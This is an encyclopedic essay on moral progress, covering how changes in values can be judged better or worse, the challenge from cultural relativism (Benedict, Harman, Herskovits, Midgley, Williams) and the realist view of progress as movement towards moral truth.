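# Defining moral improvement across cultures and eras

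## What it takes to call a change an improvement

Moral progress is improvement in moral beliefs, conduct or institutions. The idea became prominent in Europe during the Enlightenment, when thinkers such as the Marquis de Condorcet expected scientific discovery and political freedom to improve life for all of humanity. World wars and colonial conquest made that hope look naive. For much of the twentieth century, as Sauer, Blunden and colleagues observe in *Moral progress* (2021), people saw their loss of belief in moral progress as a sign of moral progress. Interest revived from the 1980s in a more modest form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes an emerging consensus that progress is possible but not inevitable, and local rather than worldwide.

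Saying that a society's values have improved requires a standard of better and worse, and the most readily available standard is the speaker's own values. By that standard, the recent past nearly always looks like progress. Values tend to change gradually, so the views of grandparents are usually closer to today's than the views of people five centuries ago, and scoring each era by its closeness to the present will show a rise towards the present whatever happened. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) attributes this point to a sceptic, who says that people who accept the mainstream views of their time will of course find them more correct than earlier ones. The sceptic calls this "pretty close to just being an analytic truth", meaning a statement true by the meaning of its words. A Spartan warrior, or a plantation owner in Virginia before the Civil War,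 would have found today's values as mistaken as people today find theirs.

*Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the resemblance problem with a chart of the difference between past values and present ones. Because the chart measures distance from the values of the person who drew it, the line will tend to fall towards zero even if values have only wandered at random. Extending the line predicts that the future will differ from the present even less than the present does, which is absurd. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel is a historical example. He traced the growth of freedom from the empires of China, India and Persia through Greece and Rome to the German world, and found its completion in the constitutional monarchy of Prussia, his own country, in his own lifetime.

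Not everyone judges the present favourably. Schwitzgebel notes the old habit of complaining about the young, and Yudkowsky, unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, could easily imagine a later civilisation condemning his own for its treatment of them. But people who can imagine that their descendants will be better may still misjudge their ancestors. A better reply is that old and new values are rarely unconnected. The new often grew out of the old, because people who lived under the old code found that it failed by its own standards. Every field also judges its past by present criteria, and chemists have no other way to judge alchemy. The connection between old and new values helps where the historical record supports it, but a change can grow out of a society's existing values and still be dreadful. Cresti (2020), in *The definition of «moral progress»*, asks what distinguishes the abolition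 of slavery from the change in morality during the Nazi era. It is not enough to answer that people came to accept abolition.

A usable standard must therefore allow unfavorable conclusions about the people who use it, as equality does. Jamieson remarks in *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002) that if equality were the only measure, one might conclude that morality has declined since humans lived as hunter-gatherers. Few people would accept equality as the only measure, but it does not simply reflect the present.

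The literature often cites the end of chattel slavery and the end of foot-binding as changes that almost everyone counts as progress. Chattel slavery was the legal ownership of people as property, and foot-binding was the Chinese custom of tightly wrapping young girls' feet to keep them small. Many writers start from such cases and look for a theory that fits them. Sauer and colleagues report the objection that this takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce Eurocentric ideas. The cases are still good tests, because a standard that could not count abolition as an improvement would lose most of its supporters. But agreement among people alive today cannot be what makes either change an improvement.

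### What people compare

A claim that morality has improved may be about a value system (the norms, ideals and priorities by which a society or group judges conduct), a single practice such as foot-binding, or a whole society, including its laws, wealth and habits. In *Moral Progress*, Musschenga and Meynen (2017) instead distinguish a moral code, the motives people act from, their behaviour, and the institutions that embody the code. They assume that these depend on one another, so that progress in one brings changes in the rest.

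That assumption looks doubtful over short periods. International law forbids slavery, yet debt bondage and forced labour persist, as Cresti acknowledges. Behaviour can also change before moral codes do. Sauer and colleagues cite the sharp fall in violence and murder in Europe from about 1450, which seems to owe more to the growing ability of states to keep the peace than to any change in moral belief. Someone comparing behaviour would report a large improvement where someone comparing codes might report none.

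Critics can judge a value system itself by its content (whom it protects, what it permits and what it gives priority to) or by its effects on the people who live under it. A critic who holds that no person can be property will fault a slaveholding code for its content, without first examining its consequences. The two judgments can conflict, because a humane rule may drive a cruel practice underground, and a harsh code of vengeance may keep the peace where there are no courts. Content can also improve without any individual becoming a better person. When Sweden gave up its eugenic sterilisation law in 1976, its institutions improved, whatever the legislators' motives were.

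Philosophers disagree about whether moral progress should be attributed to individuals or societies. In an influential 1977 article, Ruth Macklin applied the term only to societies, their institutions and their eras. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, begins with individuals, because beliefs, actions and responsibility are easiest to locate in them, and treats a progressing group as an aggregate of its members. The social level matters most for comparing value systems, since every individual's value system owes something to other people.

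### Three demands on a standard

People who want to judge value systems without merely echoing their own usually want a standard that meets three demands. It should be *viewer-independent*, so that its verdict does not depend on who is judging. It should be *culture-free*, relying on no value peculiar to one culture in either its content or its application. And it should be *timeless*, applying in the same form to every period.

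A standard can meet two of these demands and fail the third. Suppose a society improves when more of its people observe three years of mourning for a parent, as Confucian tradition prescribes. Anyone who counts correctly will get the same answer, and the count makes sense for any century, but the value behind it belongs to one tradition. The share of children vaccinated against smallpox can also be counted reliably, and parents in every culture want their children to live, but the measure is useless before the vaccine appeared in 1796 and after the disease died out in the 1970s. The standard "whatever the judge would prefer on reflection" applies to every culture and century, but different judges can get different answers.

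The mourning example also shows that one sort of viewer-independence is easy to achieve. Once somebody has named a standard, the facts determine whether a change counts as an improvement by that standard, and a Spartan and a Quaker could agree on every case. They would still disagree about whether the standard deserves any authority, which is the subject of most of the philosophical dispute.

Some philosophers think these demands are excessive. Musschenga and Meynen hold that a judgement of progress needs only an "evaluative base", a set of values and principles suited to its audience. To convince the Dutch that their institutions and behaviour have improved over a century, one can appeal to the moral tradition they now share, but convincing Europeans in general requires values common to several traditions. The Dutch comparison is a real test, because conduct and institutions might not have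 moved closer to Dutch beliefs. But it doesn't test the beliefs themselves, so anyone who asks whether today's Dutch values are better than those of 1900 faces the resemblance problem again.

Critics who say that a standard merely reflects its proposer's culture may mean that its origin, content or application is biased. Every standard originated somewhere, so its origin alone does not refute it. The digits now used worldwide came from India by way of Arabic mathematics, and nobody thinks that arithmetic is true only in India. An origin in one culture is a reason to look harder for biased content, meaning a value that outsiders do not share and have no reason to accept.

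Jamieson's "index" of moral progress shows how hard it is to settle whether such a value is present. On this index, a society improves as it ends war and slavery, reduces poverty and class privilege, expands people's liberty, gives more power to marginalized groups, and treats animals and nature with respect. Jamieson expected a wide variety of ethical theories to endorse the index, but conceded, as Musschenga and Meynen report, that it would be difficult to defend against the charge of ethnocentrism, the habit of judging other cultures by one's own. Yet a lack of endorsement does not prove bias, since slaveholders did not endorse abolition either.

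Even a principle with unbiased content can be applied in a biased way. Macklin proposed a principle of humaneness, on which one society ranks above another if its laws, customs and practices are less tolerant of human pain and suffering. A Victorian observer might have counted the pain of bound feet in China but not the pain of children working in English mills. The remedy is to apply the principle in England too, since abandoning it would only shield the mills from criticism.

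### Jamieson's naive conception and its rivals

Much of the debate about definitions refers to one that Jamieson called the Naive Conception. By this definition, moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. Consequentialists, who judge by outcomes, can use the first criterion, and deontologists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong in themselves, can use the second.

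The definition causes trouble because it counts a change as progress if the later state is better overall or if right acts become more common. If people stopped lying and the truth made most of them miserable, the state of affairs would be worse, but the change would still count as progress because right acts had become more common. Musschenga and Meynen avoid this by requiring that the later state be better overall and treating the spread of right acts as a criterion for detecting progress. Neither version explains what makes a state better or an act right. Cresti complains that philosophers have analysed "progress" at length but neglected "moral", and that without an account of "moral" nobody can tell what the change is supposed to be towards.

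Jamieson notes that the definition needs only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of states and leaves others unranked. A historian who knows that state A is better than state B can call the change from B to A progress without knowing where C ranks. The later state must also come about through the earlier one in the right way. In an example from Musschenga and Meynen, an architect who makes random alterations and happens on a better design has been lucky but has not made progress in designing. Not every causal link counts, either. If the same people stayed equally happy and one more slightly happy person came into existence, nobody would call it moral progress; "we cannot simply breed our way" to it, Jamieson writes. A brief improvement that is a necessary step towards a collapse would not qualify either.

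Accounts of moral progress differ on how long an improvement must last. Tuscany abolished the death penalty in 1786, then restored and abolished it again several times. The Kingdom of Italy abolished it in 1889, Mussolini restored it in 1930, and the 1948 constitution abolished it again. Cresti would call the short-lived gains weak moral progress, and reserves "strong" for changes that have become a consolidated trend. Albersmeier requires only some minimal duration, arguing that people's moral reasons for wanting progress to last should not determine what the word means. That seems right, because a reform can be an improvement even if an invader reverses it ten years later.

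Philosophers also disagree about whether the cause of a change matters. On the broad conception, any morally desirable change counts as moral progress, including a fall in the murder rate or a rise in life expectancy. The narrow conception, in the version by Buchanan and Powell that Sauer and colleagues take as the leading one, also requires that the change come about at least partly through people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning, motivation or virtue. If a tyrant dies of cancer, the country is better off but has made no moral progress in the narrow sense. The end of slavery counts as narrow moral progress to the extent that moral conviction helped bring it about, so judging it requires historical evidence about causes. Both conceptions still require a standard for deciding which changes are desirable.

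Claims of progress can also be global, covering humanity or history as a whole, or local, covering a particular society, period or practice. Some writers also use "local" for a single area of morality, such as the treatment of prisoners, which Musschenga and Meynen would call "partial". Sauer and colleagues list the reasons for keeping to local claims: evidence for global ones is often missing, gains in one area may bring losses in another, and the values of distant cultures may have no common measure. Albersmeier points out that this dispute is much more about where people can apply the concept with confidence than about its meaning.

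Philosophers of value have a compact notation for such comparisons. X stands for [H, t0, t1], a history H that runs from time t0 to time t1. Y stands for the baseline [H, t0, t0], in which no time has passed. Then "(China, X) > (China, Y)" means that China made moral progress between t0 and t1. A comparison of two societies has a different name on each side, and different histories if the periods or circumstances differ.

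A society can make more moral progress than another and still be the worse of the two. If societies could be scored from 0 to 10, one that rose from 2 to 5 would have made more progress than one that rose from 8 to 9, but would still be well behind. And if one society declines while its neighbour stays the same, the neighbour comes out ahead in a comparison of progress without having improved.

Comparisons between generations of one society are easier to defend than comparisons between cultures. Descent and teaching connect the generations, as Albersmeier notes, so something continuous can improve. Jamieson considers whether morality was at a higher level in Athens in the fifth century BC than in Peru in the fifteenth century AD. No process of change led from one to the other, so the claim is about relative level, not progress. Jamieson thinks people who speak of "higher" and "lower" moralities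 should explain what the metaphor means.

### Relativism and realism

Doubts about whether such an explanation exists are called relativism, a term that covers separate positions. *Descriptive relativism* is the factual claim that societies differ in their basic values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) formulates this as the claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements. *Metaethical relativism* is the claim that moral judgements are true only relative to a culture or other standpoint, so that "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. *Normative relativism* is the rule that, as Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) puts it, it is wrong "to pass judgment on or to interfere with" the practices of people who hold a different morality. Most philosophers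 deny that this rule follows from either of the other claims.

Metaethical relativism bears most directly on moral progress, and its effect depends on whose standpoint counts. If the speaker's standpoint counts, the verdict on foot-binding changes with the speaker, and no standard is independent of who is judging. If the standpoint of the people being judged counts, all observers should reach the same verdict on a mother who bound her daughter's feet in imperial China. They should also agree about a mother who did so after the custom had lost its hold. But the two verdicts come from different moral codes, and the theory gives no basis for ranking the later code above the earlier one.

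*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Some philosophers use the name for a weaker view, that moral claims are attempts to state facts and some of them are true, and treat independence from human thought as an additional claim. Even the stronger view does not explain how a person raised in one culture can recognise such truths.

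## The relativist case against a culture-free standard

Herodotus, a Greek historian of the fifth century BC, tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers. The Greeks, who cremated their dead, said they would not do it for any sum. Darius then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead, what payment would persuade them to burn the bodies instead, and the question horrified them. Herodotus thought that anyone free to choose among all the world's customs would choose those of their own people.

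Relativists draw a further conclusion from such stories, and their argument has four steps:

1. Moral codes differ at the root. Some societies would still disagree about right and wrong if they agreed about all the non-moral facts.
2. No standpoint for judging codes lies outside every code.
3. So anyone who compares two codes uses some code to do it.
4. So "better" can only mean "better by that code".

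If the argument succeeds, nobody can build a culture-free standard. A historian who calls the end of slavery an improvement and a slaveholder who called it a disaster would each be right by their own code, and there would be no further fact about which of them is right.

### How deep the differences go

Whether moral codes differ fundamentally is partly a question for anthropologists, and the modern argument began among social scientists. William Graham Sumner, an American sociologist, wrote in 1906 that "in the folkways, whatever is, is right". He meant that people learn the idea of rightness from custom, so they have no other standard for judging custom. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict gave the view its best-known form in *Patterns of Culture* (1934), a study of the Zuni of New Mexico, the Dobuans of the western Pacific and the Kwakiutl of the Canadian coast. The Zuni prized restraint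 and placed little value on personal ambition. The Dobuans lived in constant fear of treachery. Kwakiutl chiefs competed for rank by giving away or burning more property than their rivals could.

Benedict thought that each people had developed a small part of the "great arc of potential human purposes and motivations", much as each language uses only a few of the sounds a human mouth can make. She called the ends of different societies incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. *Patterns of Culture* closes with an appeal to accept "co-existing and equally valid patterns of life".

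Benedict's article on abnormal psychology contains a harder case. A Kwakiutl chief's sister and her daughter travelled to Victoria and never came back, either because they drank bad whiskey or because their boat capsized. The chief asked his warriors whether he or someone else should wail. They formed a war party, found seven men and two children asleep, killed them, and felt good when they got home that evening. Nobody supposed that the victims had caused the deaths. A death was an insult to the bereaved, who wiped it out by making another family mourn. Benedict observed that an American who felt good after such killings would count as abnormal, while among the Kwakiutl the misfit was the person who could not feel good. She concluded that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

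Different customs do not always come from different values, however. Rachels (1999), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, imagines a hungry people who refuse to eat cows because they believe that the souls of the dead live in them. They agree with everyone else that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, and differ only in believing that a cow may hold her soul. His main real example is infanticide among the Inuit in the early twentieth century. A mother nursed each child for about four years and could carry only one in her parka as the group moved in search of food. The men who hunted often died young, so if as many girls as boys had survived, there would have been too few hunters to feed everyone. Families tried adoption first and killed an infant as a last resort. Rachels infers that the Inuit valued their children much as other people do, but had to make choices that other people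 do not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Karl Duncker made the related point that killing an aged parent to spare the parent suffering, in a society that approves of it, is not the same act as a murder elsewhere, so two societies can judge the two killings differently without disagreeing.

Such explanations resolve many apparent disagreements, but they account for Inuit infanticide more easily than for the Kwakiutl raid. The raiders and Benedict's readers could agree that the sleeping men had nothing to do with the missing women and still disagree about whether killing them was a fitting response. Even so, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. *Patterns of Culture* also describes a Kwakiutl mother weeping over her dead baby, with its toys spread around her, and begging it to come back. The Kwakiutl did value life, but they differed from Benedict's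 readers over what honour required and how much a stranger's life counted against it.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams raised a different doubt in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). To report what a culture believes, an ethnographer has to decide which of its members speak for it, and that decision is not neutral. The anthropologist Edward Sapir gave a famous example in 1938. As a student he had read J. O. Dorsey's nineteenth-century account of the Omaha people, in which Dorsey would state an Omaha rule or belief and then add, "Two Crows denies this." Two Crows was a respected Omaha himself. The remark at first baffled Sapir, who had learned to think of a culture as something that all its members shared, but he later decided that Dorsey had been ahead of his time.

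Benedict warned that many cultures lack the unity of the Zuni or the Kwakiutl, and she wrote sympathetically about people whose temperament did not suit their society, such as a genial Kwakiutl nobleman who took no pleasure in humiliating his neighbours. If a society contains such people, "right by that society's code" may have no single meaning. Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, adds that philosophers who imagine communities as complete and harmonious make it hard to see how a community's norms could change. But disagreements within a society may still be basic, and a relativist can accept that people disagree fundamentally with their neighbours as well as with foreigners. The first step therefore survives in a weaker form, in which some basic disagreements are probably real but are often between groups or individuals within a culture.

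### From disagreement to relativism

Rachels's best-known objection is that even if the Greeks and the Callatiae disagreed fundamentally, nothing would follow about who was right. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat and others that it is round, but nobody concludes that geography has no truth. Inferring from disagreement that there is no moral truth is invalid because the premise concerns what people believe and the conclusion concerns what is true. Rachels adds that the conclusion may still be true, but it needs other support.

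Gilbert Harman, the philosopher who did most to revive relativism in the 1970s, accepted that moral diversity does not entail relativism. In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a debate with Judith Jarvis Thomson, he offered relativism as the best explanation of that diversity. The comparison with the flat earth then looks less damaging to relativism, because geographers can explain how people came to believe the earth was flat and can name the evidence that would correct them. A critic of the Kwakiutl raid would struggle to do either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists have to show that some fundamental moral disagreements cannot be resolved rationally.

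It is hard to show that a moral dispute is permanent. Some that once looked permanent turned out to rest partly on errors of fact, such as the belief that enslaved Africans were naturally unfit for freedom. Persistent disagreement among informed people is also common outside ethics. Philosophers have argued about free will for two thousand years, and few of them infer that people have it relative to one culture and lack it relative to another. They disagree just as stubbornly about relativism itself. So disagreement that outlasts argument is only weak evidence for relativism, since it fits equally well with there being a truth that is hard to find.

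Harman also had a positive account of what moral claims mean, which he explained by comparing them to claims about motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track. There is no answer to whether the passenger is *really* moving, because no frame of reference is privileged. Harman held that an act may likewise be wrong in relation to one moral framework and permissible in relation to another, and that no framework is the true one. People who call an act simply wrong leave out the framework, often without realising that there is one, just as people who say the passenger is moving leave out the frame of reference.

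For an important class of moral judgements, Harman identified the framework with an implicit agreement. Telling someone "you ought not to do that" implies that the person has a motivating reason not to, and he thought people have such reasons only if they have agreed with others on how to behave. These "inner judgements" therefore do not apply to people outside the agreement. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) he thought it odd to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews, because this suggests that Hitler had reasons he evidently lacked. One could still call Hitler evil and say that the killing ought never to have happened. Many philosophers disagree with Harman and hold that a moral demand can apply to people even if they have no motivation to obey it.

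The comparison with motion shows that a relative fact can be a genuine fact, but it supports the fourth step of the argument less than it may seem to. In classical mechanics, observers moving steadily relative to one another disagree about a train's speed but agree about its acceleration. Harman's comparison leaves open the possibility that two moral frameworks might likewise describe a slave society in quite different terms and still agree that ending slavery made it better. Physicists also have exact rules for converting measurements from one observer's frame to another's, and nobody has found such rules for moralities.

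Another difference is that people look to a moral framework for guidance, whereas nobody thinks the railway track has the authority to settle how fast a passenger ought to move. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, presses this point against versions of relativism on which right and wrong depend on the attitudes of the speaker or of whoever is assessing what the speaker said. Why should that person's likes and dislikes decide the matter? An agreement among many people may have more claim on its members than one person's taste, but relativists still need to explain why it binds a member who thinks it cruel.

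Carol Rovane, another relativist, avoids the argument from disagreement. She thinks people may live in different moral worlds whose truths have no logical bearing on one another. These truths do not contradict each other, because they lack a common subject, yet nobody could live in both worlds at once. She accepts that people might therefore be unable to teach or learn morality across such a boundary. That would rule out a common standard more firmly than disagreement could. But actual societies that fit this description are hard to find, given how often people have adopted moral ideas from foreigners.

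### What relativists can still compare

The third step, that anyone who compares two codes uses some code to do it, leaves out comparisons that may not be moral at all. Jesse Prinz, who defends relativism in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), relies on such comparisons. On his theory, an act is wrong if an observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it. A Roman who enjoyed gladiatorial combat and a modern reader who finds it revolting can therefore both speak truly when one calls it right and the other calls it wrong. When a society's sentiments change, its members are much like religious converts. They condemn what they used to approve, and they call the change progress because they look back on it with their new sentiments. Prinz still allows that one morality can do better than another by standards outside morality, such as consistency, social stability and the well-being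 of the people who live by it.

These extramoral standards are useful, but less decisive than they seem. Consistency is the easiest to apply without taking a moral side. In 1800 the United States had a founding declaration that all men are created equal and laws that treated some men as property, and a Zuni or a Spartan could have pointed out the conflict. But a society can remove such a conflict by giving up either the principle or the practice. The abolitionists wanted to free the slaves, while in 1848 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina attacked the claim of equality as a dangerous error. Judging by stability can favour a long-lived despotism over a turbulent democracy. Judging by well-being depends on whose well-being one counts. A slaveholding code may do well if only the masters count, and the decision to count the slaves equally is a moral one.

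Benedict made similar comparisons, despite her phrase about equally valid patterns. In the book's penultimate chapter she wrote that "real improvements in the social order" are possible, and that people can find them by weighing the resources an institution wastes, the bad behaviour it encourages, and the "human suffering and frustration" it causes. She thought Kwakiutl rivalry wasteful, with its bonfires of blankets and canoes, and she found the same waste in the American town that sociologists had studied as Middletown, where families bought houses and clothes to keep up with their neighbours. She granted that a people may accept such losses for the way of life they prefer. If suffering counts against an institution in every society, however, her measure does not belong to any one of them.

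Rachels proposes much the same test, which is whether a practice promotes or hinders the welfare of the people it affects. He doubts that anyone would see this as a foreign standard, because all cultures value human happiness. Whether they do, and whether they mean the same thing by it, are empirical questions. But the proposal exposes a gap between the third and fourth steps of the relativist argument. Even if every comparison starts from some code, a verdict that depends on a value found in all codes is not peculiar to any culture. It satisfies the demand for a culture-free standard without anyone having stood outside every culture. Some relativists, including David Wong and J. David Velleman, have looked for limits on acceptable moralities in the purposes that all moralities serve.

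### Herskovits and the demand for tolerance

In 1947, a United Nations commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt was preparing a declaration of human rights. Melville Herskovits, like Benedict a student of Franz Boas, wrote the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* in response. He asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings and not just list the values prevalent in Western Europe and America. He argued that individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so nobody can respect the individual while despising the culture. He also wrote that "no technique of qualitatively evaluating cultures has been discovered" and that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from.

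Herskovits's evidence was mostly historical. Colonial powers had used talk of a "white man's burden" to justify exploiting millions of people and ruling them without their consent, and had treated other ways of living as proof of inferiority. He recalled that slave-owners had helped to write the American Declaration of Independence. These are strong moral reasons to distrust people who announce universal values while holding power over others. When Herskovits condemned colonial rule as a disaster for mankind, he meant more than that it violated the code of American anthropologists.

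The lack of a technique for ranking cultures does not support respect for them, either. If nobody can show that one culture is better than another, that is as compatible with a conqueror's indifference as with an anthropologist's admiration. Respect follows only if people ought to respect what they cannot rank, and Herskovits applied that demand to everyone, including peoples whose own values favoured conquest. He evidently saw the difficulty. Where a government oppresses its citizens or attacks weaker peoples, he wrote, "underlying cultural values may be called on" to restrain it. He gave no reason to expect that every aggressor has such values. His principle that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom" is worse, since the dominant part of a society can define freedom in a way that excludes the people it enslaves.

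A later edition of *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* contains a possible defence. The norms of a culture might be supreme only within its own borders, so that German soldiers who entered Poland in 1939 came under Polish norms, which forbade the slaughter of Poles. But this rule would have to hold for Germans even if their own code rejected it, and it would not have protected German Jews inside Germany. Bernard Williams, the British moral philosopher, had made the underlying criticism in *Morality* (1972). People who say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and then conclude that it is wrong to interfere with other societies, are using "wrong" in a sense they have just declared impossible.

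Relativists can escape the inconsistency by giving up the universal demand for tolerance and treating it as one value among others, binding on those whose code includes it. This makes relativism coherent but removes much of what attracted Herskovits to it, because such a relativist can object to an empire whose code approves of empire only by appealing to the relativist's own code.

The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. Its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which members adopted by majority vote, takes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its baseline and commits anthropologists to "protest and oppose" when any society denies people the chance to realise their capacity for culture. It sets a moral standard for every culture by allowing people and groups to live as they choose only "so long as such activities do not diminish the same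 capacities of others". The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* goes further and describes human rights as inherent in human existence, though it also calls earlier attempts to write them down "culture-bound". It records that Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, although the association's journal had printed it under the name of the Executive Board.

A vote cannot refute a philosophical position, and members may have wanted human rights for practical reasons. Still, the change shows how respect for cultures led many anthropologists to a standard that applied across cultures. By the 1990s they were campaigning for vulnerable indigenous peoples, and they needed to be able to say that those peoples' attackers were doing wrong, even if the attackers' own culture approved.

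### Reformers, samurai and distant societies

If a society's code determines what is right in that society, it is hard to see how anyone could improve the code. Rachels allows that a relativist can recognise one sort of reform, in which a society comes to live up to ideals it already has. Martin Luther King Jr. partly fits this description, since in 1963 he called the Declaration of Independence a promissory note on which America had defaulted. But suppose a Spartan had rejected Sparta's ideals themselves, including the subjection of the helots, the serfs who farmed the land. On this version of relativism, the critic would have been wrong by definition. If enough other Spartans had come to agree, the critic would have become right, though the helots' suffering had not changed.

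Relativists can reply that Sparta never had a single code. The helots presumably had their own views about their subjection, and a Spartan critic might have shared them. Sodoma similarly argues that relativists should give up the picture of harmonious communities, which would let them describe how a community's norms change through conflict. On this view the reformer is no longer wrong by definition, but it is unclear whose norms count. If each party's norms count for that party, the critic and the defenders of Spartan custom were both right by their own standards, and a victory for the critic would have changed which norms prevailed without making them better. The existence of conflict therefore does not provide a standard for judging whether norms have improved, though Sodoma, building on Velleman's work, thinks a relativist can provide one.

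In *Trying Out One's New Sword* (1981), the British philosopher Mary Midgley attacked "moral isolationism", the belief that outsiders can never judge another culture's practices. Her example was *tsujigiri*, a Japanese practice in which a samurai tested a new sword on a passer-by and was disgraced if it did not cut through the victim in a single stroke. Midgley pointed out that moral isolationism would forbid praise as well as blame. Outsiders could not admire Japanese courage or craftsmanship, and Japanese visitors could not criticise Britain. She then imagined someone defending the samurai by explaining the importance of discipline and loyalty in his life, and perhaps suggesting that the victims had consented. Such a defender is trying to show that the practice meets standards the listener already accepts, and consent would be irrelevant unless it mattered in Japan too.

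The historical record supports Midgley's argument better than her own account does. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned *tsujigiri* early in the seventeenth century and made it punishable by death, so people in Japan recognized without foreign criticism that killing passers-by was wrong. As with Two Crows, what was presented as the culture's view was only one view within it. Midgley's argument is most effective against people who think that cultures cannot understand one another. It is less effective against Harman, who could fully understand the samurai and still hold that there is no neutral framework for condemning him.

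Williams defended a more limited position, which he called the relativism of distance. *The Truth in Relativism* (1975) distinguishes real confrontations between ways of life from notional ones. A confrontation is real if a group could adopt the other way of life in their own circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality, and notional if they could not. Nobody today can become a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, and in Williams's view words like "right" and "wrong" have no real point for such lives. He did not extend this to present-day foreign cultures, because contact between societies has made confrontations with them real. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he also thought that justice might be an exception, since calling past societies unjust does seem to make sense.

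If Williams is right, ranking modern Europe above Bronze Age Europe would be pointless, though not necessarily false. One may doubt this, because a person deciding how far to admire Homer's heroes has a use for the thought that they enslaved the women of the cities they sacked. In any case, the relativism of distance applies to few of the changes that matter most in debates about moral progress. Slavery and abolition, for example, were both real options for the people who clashed over them. A Virginian planter in 1850 lived within a few days' journey of states that had already abolished slavery.

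### Calling the past wrong from the present

Eduardo Pérez Navarro argues that relativists, and only relativists, can rationally speak of moral progress. His argument depends on distinguishing two ways the truth of a moral claim could be relative, which *The Way Things Go* explains with an example. Beth says that eating black pudding, a sausage made with blood, isn't morally wrong. Her moral standard permits it, but Alice's forbids it. Should Alice accept that what Beth said is true?

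An *objectivist* answers that the truth of Beth's claim depends on whether eating black pudding is wrong, regardless of anyone's standard. A *contextualist* answers that Alice should apply the standard relevant where Beth made the claim, normally Beth's own. Alice must then accept that Beth spoke truly, even though Alice thinks the practice is wrong. A *relativist*, in Pérez Navarro's narrower use of the word, answers that Alice should apply the standard relevant in the "context of assessment", the situation in which somebody is considering whether the claim is true. That would normally be Alice's own standard, so she should judge Beth's claim false. Beth can apply the same rule and judge Alice's view false.

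The three answers lead to different judgments about the past. Suppose a planter said in 1850 that slavery was permissible. A contextualist today has to accept that he spoke truly, because the planter's own standard permitted slavery. This version of relativism invites the charge that "anything goes". On the assessment view, people today apply today's standard and judge that he spoke falsely, without having to add that he was right for his time.

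Pérez Navarro (2023), in *Friends with the good*, applies this to progress. He argues that people can rationally call a past change of opinion progress only if they regard the earlier moral claims as plainly false and remain open to changing their own minds. Contextualists cannot regard the earlier claims as plainly false. Objectivists seem able to, but he thinks they can combine this with openness only by suspending judgement or by assuming that they occupy "God's point of view". Relativists about the context of assessment can do both. They call the planter's claim false by the standard that applies now, and recognise that a later assessor may correctly apply a different one.

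The objection to objectivism is unconvincing. A geologist can hold that the earth is about 4.5 billion years old, reject the Victorian estimate of under 100 million as false, and admit that new evidence might change the figure. A moral objectivist can treat the wrongness of slavery in the same way, without suspending judgement or claiming God's point of view. Geologists do have agreed methods for correcting errors, and objectivists owe an account of what plays that part in ethics, but owing that account does not make it irrational for them to claim some moral truths.

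Pérez Navarro shows that relativists can call abolition progress without contradicting themselves. But his semantics, an account of when it is correct to call a moral claim true, is equally available to everyone. The planter, judging the present by his own standard, could correctly call abolition a decline. If a country brought slavery back and its people came to approve, they could correctly call the return of slavery progress, and they would be as rational as the abolitionists were. Nearly any lasting change in values would look like an improvement to the people who ended up holding the new ones, which is the resemblance problem again. Finding a reason to side with the abolitionist requires comparing what the two standards permit people to do to one another, and the semantics does not include that comparison.

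## Improvement as movement towards objective moral truth

Moral realists think there is a correct answer to whether the planter's standard or the abolitionist's is better. By their definition, a value system improves when its content comes closer to moral truths that hold whatever anyone believes. The planter of 1850 was mistaken about slavery much as a surveyor can be mistaken about the height of a mountain, and he would still have been mistaken if everyone had agreed with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the discovery model of moral progress.

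In principle, the definition meets all three demands on a standard. It is viewer-independent, because the distance between a code and the truth does not depend on who estimates it. It is culture-free, because moral truths, like those of arithmetic, do not depend on which people first noticed them. It is timeless, because the same truths apply to Sparta, imperial China and the present. It also allows people to judge their own values unfavourably, since today's values might be further from the truth than those of some earlier society.

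But the definition does not specify which moral claims are true. Anyone who uses it must add an account of what moral truth consists of, such as the greatest happiness or equal respect for persons. A famous argument by G. E. Moore challenges such accounts.

### Moore's open question

Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good" in other terms. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasure is good would only be asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. But people who understand both words can disagree about whether some pleasures, such as the pleasure of watching a rival fail, are good. Moore expected the same test to defeat every other definition. He concluded that goodness is a simple property, which nobody can analyse into parts and no natural science can study.

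G. E. Moore accused Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, of writing as though "more evolved" meant "better". A person can agree that industrial Britain was more evolved than a band of hunters and still wonder whether it was better. The argument works equally well against Benedict's remark that morality is a convenient term for socially approved habits. A Kwakiutl who knew that his neighbours approved of a raid could still have asked whether it was good.

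The realist definition escapes the argument only because it is so uninformative. It explains one moral term, improvement, using another, moral truth. Once a realist adds that moral truth is about happiness or equality, people can ask whether a happier or more equal society is really better.

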